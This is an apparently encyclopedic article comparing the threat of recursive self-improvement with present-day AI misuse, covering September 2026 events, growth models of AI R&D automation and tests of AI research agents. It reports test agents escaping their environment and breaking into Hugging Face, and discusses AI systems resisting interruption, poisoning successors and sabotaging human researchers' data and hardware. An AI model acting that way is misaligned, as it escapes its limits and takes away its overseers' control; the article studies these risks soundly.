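# Self-improving AI and present-day misuse of AI: how the two threats compare in evidence and urgency

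## The two threats and how they came to be set against each other

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human direction. Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misuse is already happening, and the evidence for it includes victims, suspects and loss figures. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense has not happened, so the case for fearing it rests on trends, models and argument. The people who fear it most reply that it may be impossible to stop by the time anyone can observe it.

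The two threats became competing subjects of public debate in September 2026. Within one week, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published case reports of criminals and states using its products, and two of its former researchers explained why they had left. In the same week, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and President Donald Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

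### What recursive self-improvement means

The idea of self-improving AI is much older than the technology. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his description of the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good's argument for rapid improvement gives no reason to expect that the machine would be docile.

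It also leaves out the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. A better designer speeds up progress only if its ability grows faster than the problems get harder. Researchers model this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because growth in automated research labour outpaces diminishing returns, but not when r is below 1. Acceleration could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone, without more or better chips, brings years of advances in months or less.

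The current wording comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which appeared on 4 June, according to Fortune (2026). They apply the term to a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This definition is easier to meet than Good's, which required a machine to surpass people at everything. A system that was good at building AI could meet Anthropic's definition even if it were mediocre at many other jobs. Anthropic adds that the industry has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

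People use the phrase "self-improving AI" for at least three things. The oldest is a single program that rewrites its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a "seed AI" that could modify its own architecture. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber produced a theoretical design for a "Gödel machine", which changes a part of itself only after proving that the change will help. Today's frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, don't fit this description well. Their abilities lie in billions of numerical settings that emerge from training, and building a substantially better model usually takes another training run and a great deal of compute (the computing power used to train models, run them and test ideas).

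AI R&D automation is the share of the work of researching and building AI that AI systems do themselves. An engineer gives a task to an agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps with little human input, and then checks the result. This is ordinary practice at the leading companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic puts the share of its research and development "led" by Claude at 26%. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

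Recursive self-improvement proper begins when people no longer need to do the work of improving an AI system. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described someone telling a system to make a better version of itself, and the system doing so on its own. He put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

The confusion is easy to find, even among people who know the subject well. The same Axios article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that merely speeds up AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", three months after his own company had written that it was not there yet. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant that automation was speeding up, as his later phrasing suggests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace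 the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which makes sense only if the full version has not happened yet. The distinction matters for reading evidence because a company's figure for the share of code its models write is direct evidence of automation, but only indirect evidence of whether a system could manage without people.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, raised a further problem in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* A recursive function takes its own output as its input, so each AI "child" would produce a child of its own. But something has to define "better", and if each generation may refine that definition, the AI could differ greatly from the original system after a few generations. Zittrain took this as a sign that such a process is both dangerous and hard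 to start.

### From faster research to catastrophe

A faster laboratory is not a catastrophe. The worry needs a chain of further steps, and the usual account has three.

The concern about self-improving AI starts with the possibility that it will advance faster than society can respond. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI models, it notes, went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If several years of progress arrived within months, a legislature could finish a law about systems no longer in use. Anthropic notes that much of the world would keep its old pace, since a drug's long-term effects would still take decades to observe and elections would still follow constitutional schedules.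 That limits both how quickly a laboratory with rapidly self-improving AI could transform daily life and how quickly society could respond.

Next, oversight weakens. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the idea as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems, at time t, to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap G widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. The formula is shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

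Self-improvement could widen the gap in two ways. Machines may produce code and experiments faster than people can review them, and models may pass flaws on to the models they build. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models (behaviour that departs from what their makers intended) compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. The extreme outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. This could happen without any hostility, since a system pursuing a badly specified goal might resist interruption because it would prevent the system from finishing.

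Power then concentrates, either in people or in the AI systems themselves. In the first case, a company or government with the only self-improving system might gain a lead that no rival, court or electorate could check. Quartz, writing about an essay Amodei published in January 2026, cites his image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and interprets the danger as power that scales faster than institutions do. In the second case, Scribner relays the concern that self-copying AI systems could undergo a kind of selection, with those best at acquiring compute and money growing fastest. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three possible endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future.

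Each link needs its own support. Proof that AI speeds up research would not show that oversight must fail, and even if oversight did fail, the failure might not be permanent. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that there might well be ways to reverse course, but that people might be unwilling to use them because they would hate to give up the benefits of cheap superintelligence. He also relayed a sceptic's objection, which seems fair, that saying a superintelligence can outwit humanity "by definition" assumes the conclusion.

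### Misuse and the people behind it

Misuse begins with a person's intent and requires no such chain. The AI system may work exactly as its developer designed it to. Security professionals call the person, group, company or state behind an attack a threat actor. Three groups of threat actors matter most here.

Criminals want money, and use AI for fraud, theft and extortion. States and the groups they sponsor want intelligence, influence or control over their critics. Commercial spyware vendors are private companies that sell tools, mostly to governments, for secretly breaking into phones and computers. The most valuable of those tools exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. These vendors seek profit, as criminals do, but have the same targets as states and often work under legal contracts, which makes them difficult for law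 enforcement to deal with. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents all three groups and politically motivated individuals, who fit none of them.

Fraud, espionage and phone-hacking all existed before language models, so a count of crimes that involve AI does not measure the harm AI adds. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more someone achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. It says its published cases are the most notable ones and not typical misuse. A company's records also cover only its own service. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without its maker's supervision, and nobody compiles a comparable record of what people do with these models.

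Some incidents fit neither threat. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. This was neither misuse nor self-improvement, since no attacker had directed the break-in and no system had built a successor, but it shaped what followed in September.

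### September 2026

Warnings about the pace of AI development had been growing for months. Anthropic wrote in June that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development.

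On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, so he was describing work he had helped to do. Some headlines wrongly called him a safety researcher. Anthropic published its misuse report on Thursday. On Friday Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team two weeks earlier, published his own reasons for leaving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) recounts his central complaint, that a company could lose control of a system, or make a sudden leap in capability, without the public ever learning of it. Benton said he would join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI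 risks independently.

Amodei then published his essay on Saturday 12 September, calling for capabilities to grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, agreed with him the same day.

The political response came in less than two days. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that on Sunday Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising fears they should not raise, and that America had to stay ahead of China. It also reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them and to stop pretending they needed permission. He also told them to stop presenting their motive as purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims. On Monday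 Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". As quoted in NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*, the post also applied that label to "all other things bad", which, read literally, would include misuse. He was milder when he spoke to a conference by telephone the same day, saying that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism*.

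Amodei lists loss of control and misuse side by side, and his company published the misuse report, so the week was not a debate between one camp afraid of self-improvement and another afraid of misuse. Much of the contrast came from the timing of events and from news stories that had to cover them all together. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) covered the blocked misuse, the Hugging Face break-in, the resignations and the slowdown plan in a single article. A reader could reasonably wonder which of these to worry about.

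Washington's next step also addressed both threats. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several technology companies, including Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies promised safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and controls to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

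### What "outweigh" can mean

Which threat deserves more concern depends on the measure used, and people who disagree about it are often using different measures.

Public attention is the scarcest of these and the hardest to steer. A warning about extinction may push a report on spyware off the front page, but it may also bring the report readers who would otherwise have missed it.

Money is easier to count, but it can't always be assigned to just one of the threats. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic devoted 6 to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Spending on monitoring might help to catch both misbehaving agents and malicious customers, whereas compensating fraud victims does nothing about loss of control.

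Research depends on people whose skills transfer only partly between the two problems. An investigator who traces hacking groups cannot simply take over the study of how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors. Moving staff from one problem to the other is therefore harder than it looks in a budget table.

The same law can often address both threats, as the September accord is meant to do and as outside testing and audits could. But some rules address only one. The speed limits in Amodei's November proposals are aimed at recursive self-improvement and would do nothing to stop a fraudster using a model already on sale.

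Which threat to address first is a separate question from which is more likely or more dangerous. Amodei's January essay discussed AI systems going rogue first, then human misuse, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Someone could start with misuse because its victims exist now and several of the remedies are already known, even if they didn't think it the greater danger. Someone else could start with self-improvement, even if they thought it unlikely, because a safeguard would have to be in place before it began.

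## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up its own development

I. J. Good's argument gives no way to tell whether a machine that designs better machines would keep accelerating progress or stall. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones addressed a very similar problem by modelling technological progress as a balance between growing research effort and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers have since applied his model to AI, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) bring much of this work together in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is possible, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

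### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI adds to the research workforce. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how large its workforce would become if its AI systems matched top human researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction.

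This workforce then looks for better software, such as more efficient training methods or better training data. If it finds a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns, and the larger workforce starts on the next improvement. Making the model more capable has a similar effect, because more capable researchers get more done. A round of software improvement can be much quicker than a round of hardware improvement, which takes years of construction and manufacturing.

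Chip design has had a feedback loop like this for decades, since better computers run better design tools. But people still did much of the designing, and their number didn't grow with the speed of the chips. In AI research, AI systems could eventually do all of the work of improving AI.

### The growth model and r

The standard model fits on one line:

dS/dt = c × L^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the quality of AI software, which can be pictured as the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. dS/dt is the speed at which S rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. The benefit is smaller when λ is below 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant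 that makes the units match.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is the percentage improvement per month or year:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ ÷ S^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as S rises. At β = 1, it halves every time software quality doubles, so a company that wants steady growth has to keep hiring.

Full automation changes what L depends on. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour grows in step with software quality, so L = k × S, where k is another constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

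growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. Growth speeds up as software improves if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1, even though AI systems do all the work.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of S | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
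|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 7.4 months | 6.0 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 3.4 months |
| Fourth | 11.2 months | 6.0 months | 2.6 months |
| Fifth | 13.8 months | 6.0 months | 2.0 months |
| All five | about 47 months | 30 months | about 19 months |

The software ends up 32 times better in every column. At r = 0.7, progress dwindles even under full automation. At r = 1.4, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 25 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Infinitely good software is not a realistic expectation, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress approaches physical and computational limits. No one knows how far away those limits are.

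### Estimates of r

No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can measure r under full automation. Researchers instead estimate it from how past progress responded as the number of researchers grew. Ho and Whitfill did this for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

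Chan and colleagues base their main calculation on these figures. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The pace of progress then reaches ten times its starting level after about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months after full automation. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The result holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

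The data behind these estimates are limited. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, run from about 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. They measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little.

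A more serious problem is that the number of chips grew quickly over the same years. If some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers came from the extra chips, the true r is lower. Other omissions tend to make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and they may undervalue gains in ability, since a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace an exceptional one.

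The 17 months also depend on the difference between λ and β, which determines how fast progress accelerates if their ratio, r, is high enough for it to accelerate at all. An average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas the usual theory keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers get in each other's way. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

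Other estimates don't settle the matter. One estimate of r for computer chess is 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that an explosion, if one occurs, would compress more than three years of progress into one. These percentages are informed judgements about the same small body of data, so they shouldn't count as additional evidence.

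### Five frictions

The model already includes diminishing returns, as β. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required far more researchers over time. AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The other four frictions are not included in r, so they could stop an explosion even if r is well above 1.

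Compute is probably the most contested constraint. Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

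How badly this would slow them depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which the two are poor substitutes. With equal weight on each, it looks like this:

pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, and both start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) is negative when each input needs the other. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about tenfold, and unlimited labour speeds it up only about 30-fold. At that limit, a year's progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. A compute bottleneck of this strength would therefore cut an explosion short but not prevent it.

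Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily the inputs can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their estimates range from not at all to easily. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If a convincing experiment needs 1% of the computing power of a frontier training run, more efficient software doesn't let the company run more useful experiments. It reduces the computing power needed for a given experiment, but raises the standard for a frontier model by the same factor. If small experiments are enough, the same gain in efficiency lets the company run more of them. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion in the first case, and that nobody yet knows which case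 is real. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, which is some evidence for the second.

Some software improvements are also useful only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute and much smaller ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two toy formulas, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute for training. If ability equals A × T, better algorithms help without limit. If it equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller, better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 100 to 1,000 increases ability tenfold under the first formula and not at all under the second. Past estimates of software progress are based on something like the first formula.

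A shortage of data may limit AI progress in some subjects but not others. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly got around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from automatic checks of whether they worked. AI research has many tasks that can be checked this way, but biology has fewer because laboratory results take time and money. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are extraordinary at improving software but much less impressive in other fields.

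Hard-to-automate tasks limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI systems finish 90% of the research instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole process runs only ten times faster. To double the speed again, the human share has to fall to 5%. So the speed of automation matters as much as its level. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. In their simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Research in other sectors and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, strengthen the software loop in that simulation. The simulation doesn't provide evidence on which research tasks will be hard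 to automate, and Chan and colleagues say that there are no such data.

The last friction is the length of training runs. A frontier run can take three months or more, regardless of how capable the researchers are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, however, that runs could get shorter, because better algorithms have historically made training more efficient. Companies can also keep improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues accept both possibilities but found no direct evidence of how far either can go.

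### Where the 2026 papers disagree

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this delay changes the mathematics. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain feeds back at once. In practice, a company has to finish one improvement before using it to make the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

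In an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computer speeds double in two years and AI systems do all the work of doubling them. After the first doubling the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and by the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite. This result requires the time per doubling to shrink to zero, but chip factories can't be built in an instant. Ord thinks it very likely that AI development also has a minimum time per generation. Progress would then go from steady growth at human speed, through a period of acceleration as automation shortens each generation, to steady but much faster growth at machine speed, and would finally level off.

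In the worked example with r = 1.4, the fifth doubling takes two months, less than one long training run. This is possible because a single run could bring several doublings at once, but the standard model's assumption of instant feedback already matters by this point.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, raises a different objection, that the standard model treats S as a single number. In that model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of compute yields on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. If only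 efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. When capability improves alone, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the automated workforce never grows.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by the growth of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. Capability is harder to observe, so Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra compute and allowing for how far research tasks depend on one another, Tadepalli arrives at 3.45 for capability.

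So capability appears to exceed the threshold comfortably, and efficiency barely does. In 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the most contested friction, which is the compute needed for experiments and training. The finding that efficiency is the weaker side is sturdier, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

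Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself today, while people are still part of it. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
- the response of AI capabilities to better software, which they put at 6.5, with capabilities measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks;
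- the extra research effort that a company gets from one more point on that index, for which they have almost no evidence.

The product exceeds 1 if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the gains over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point over that range. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But they also expect the return per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

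An r of 1.2 to 1.9 describes what would happen after full automation, so it mostly doesn't conflict with Chan and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the same paper and agree that the threshold still lies ahead. However, replacing the assumed return of 1 with 1.9 would lower the threshold from 15% to about 8%, which the rough figure of 9% would exceed, though the two papers don't define the return in quite the same way. Because the result flips within the range of published estimates, it is weak evidence in either direction.

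In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration is equivalent to reaching infinity in finite time, but Ord's analysis attributes this result to the use of continuous equations. The disagreement matters less for safety because, as Ord notes, even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

They also disagree about measurement. Tadepalli's high figure for capability, 3.45, rests on METR's time horizon. Ord points out that this measure could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn continually. The figure may therefore reflect routine computer work more than research, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

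Cunningham and colleagues similarly worry that an AI system might become very good at the narrow skills that improve software while its broader economic value grows slowly. They also expect "growth spurts". If a training process has two equally costly parts and AI makes one free, the total cost halves once and then stops falling. Progress would look explosive for a while, then be limited by the part that AI hadn't improved.

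Revenue could restart a stalled loop, because more capable systems earn money to buy chips and data, which make the next system more capable. Forethought rates this route as stronger than software alone. It estimates a chance of about 65% that better chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself, and about 80% that expanding chip production could. This route is slower because it depends on factories. In their review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek found that automating research would hasten a rapid transformation of the economy but might not produce one by itself.

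### How far a measurement could settle it

The models help researchers identify what to measure. For instance, nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and several proposals for mandatory reporting are a response to that lack of data.

Even better data would be hard to interpret. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model with delayed feedback and finds that rapid growth in capabilities is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the self-improvement loop has passed its threshold. A company that doubles its chips and staff will progress faster even if the loop is weak, and a loop could pass the threshold while progress is still slow. Company figures on acceleration therefore can't be read as a measure of the loop alone, because they also include the effect of spending.

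Even a perfect measurement of today's feedback loop wouldn't settle what happens later. Ord shows that whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the whole future path of returns, which can strengthen or weaken over time. A measured return above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. The equations have also been tested on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, so applying them to a workforce that grows a hundredfold within months or years is a very long extrapolation.

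S measures how good the software is. The equation has no variable for danger, human oversight, the goals of an AI system or the concentration of power. An r of 1.4 would support only the first step in the argument that faster research leads to catastrophe. Progress could also be dangerous if r were 0.7, because a temporary burst could still be too fast for people to supervise.

### Whether an AI system would build its own successor

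The substitution L = k × S contains one more assumption, which is that every copy of an AI system will work on improving AI. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, challenged it in a paper that predates most of these models. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI system with goals of its own would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have. (Salib treats words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

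The argument depends on how training shapes goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were always scarce in training, so the system learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers later put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, a system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a better successor with the same reward, the successor might come to value casting metal instead. The first system would then have a more powerful rival with what it considers the wrong goal. Using the same reward doesn't prevent this, because the goals that matter emerge in training and nobody can determine them by inspecting the finished model.

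Salib then asks in what order an AI system would gain three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Recognising the risk looks easiest, since most people can understand the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Alignment looks hardest, since nobody has solved it. A system that gained the abilities in this order could improve itself but would choose not to until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

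The argument depends heavily on that condition. AI systems already do much of the research at leading companies because people tell them to, and Claude "leads" about a quarter of it at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues list disobedience, cheating and misreporting among the faults of current systems, but they don't mention refusals to help build a successor. Salib concedes that people could push ahead on their own, and that the argument doesn't cover systems with no model of their own goals. A company that wants automated research would have good reason to prefer such systems.

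The argument is also based on a choice between building a successor and staying unchanged. AI systems would rarely have that choice, because companies replace their models within months. A system that expected to be replaced anyway might serve its own goals better by helping to build the next model and shaping its goals than by staying out of the work. Salib counts replacement by newer human-built models as a further reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. But it could equally be a reason for them to take part and tamper with the new models. Chan and colleagues describe this danger when they warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors.

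The expected pause might also be short. Salib assumes that alignment is about as hard for AI systems as for people. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own produced better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did. That problem is only a small part of alignment, but the result suggests that the ability to improve AI and the ability to align it may arrive closer together than Salib supposed. A system that learned to align its successors with its own goals, whatever they were, would have no further reason to wait.

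In the growth model, reluctance matters only if it is nearly universal or grows with ability. If half of all copies refused to work on AI research, L would be half as large at every level of S. With λ at 1, progress would be half as fast but would still accelerate, because r would stay the same. Salib answers that the first few capable systems might coordinate and stop human researchers as well, by corrupting their data, planting bugs in their code and damaging their hardware. That might prevent an intelligence explosion, but people would already have lost control of those systems.

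## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

The growth models describe what would happen if AI systems did all of AI research, and experiments can show how much of it they can do today. In a controlled test, researchers fix the task and scoring in advance so they can compare successive AI models with each other and sometimes with people doing the same work. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models improved very fast on research tasks with a clear goal and a score, but did much worse when they had to judge what was worth doing.

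### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

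The possible speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from the code that trains frontier models, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. Anthropic also warns against reading the figure as a real-world speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task. The human figure covers only about a working day, so it doesn't show what the same person could achieve in a month.

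Models have also become good at repeating other people's research. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results, so here too it starts with a known target. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to roughly the maximum score 15 months later.

### An open problem in AI safety

Anthropic researchers also gave agents an unsolved problem. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully check. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak AI model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples and makes many mistakes. The challenge is to train the strong model on these labels so that it ends up much better than the weak one.

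Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were both small open-weight models, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (P − P_weak) ÷ (P_ceiling − P_weak)

P is the strong model's performance after training with the new method, P_weak is the teacher's performance, and P_ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

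Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results and shared their findings on a forum. They worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents, which could build on the researchers' code and had about seven times as many working hours, assuming the two people worked eight-hour days. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the people were tuning known ones.

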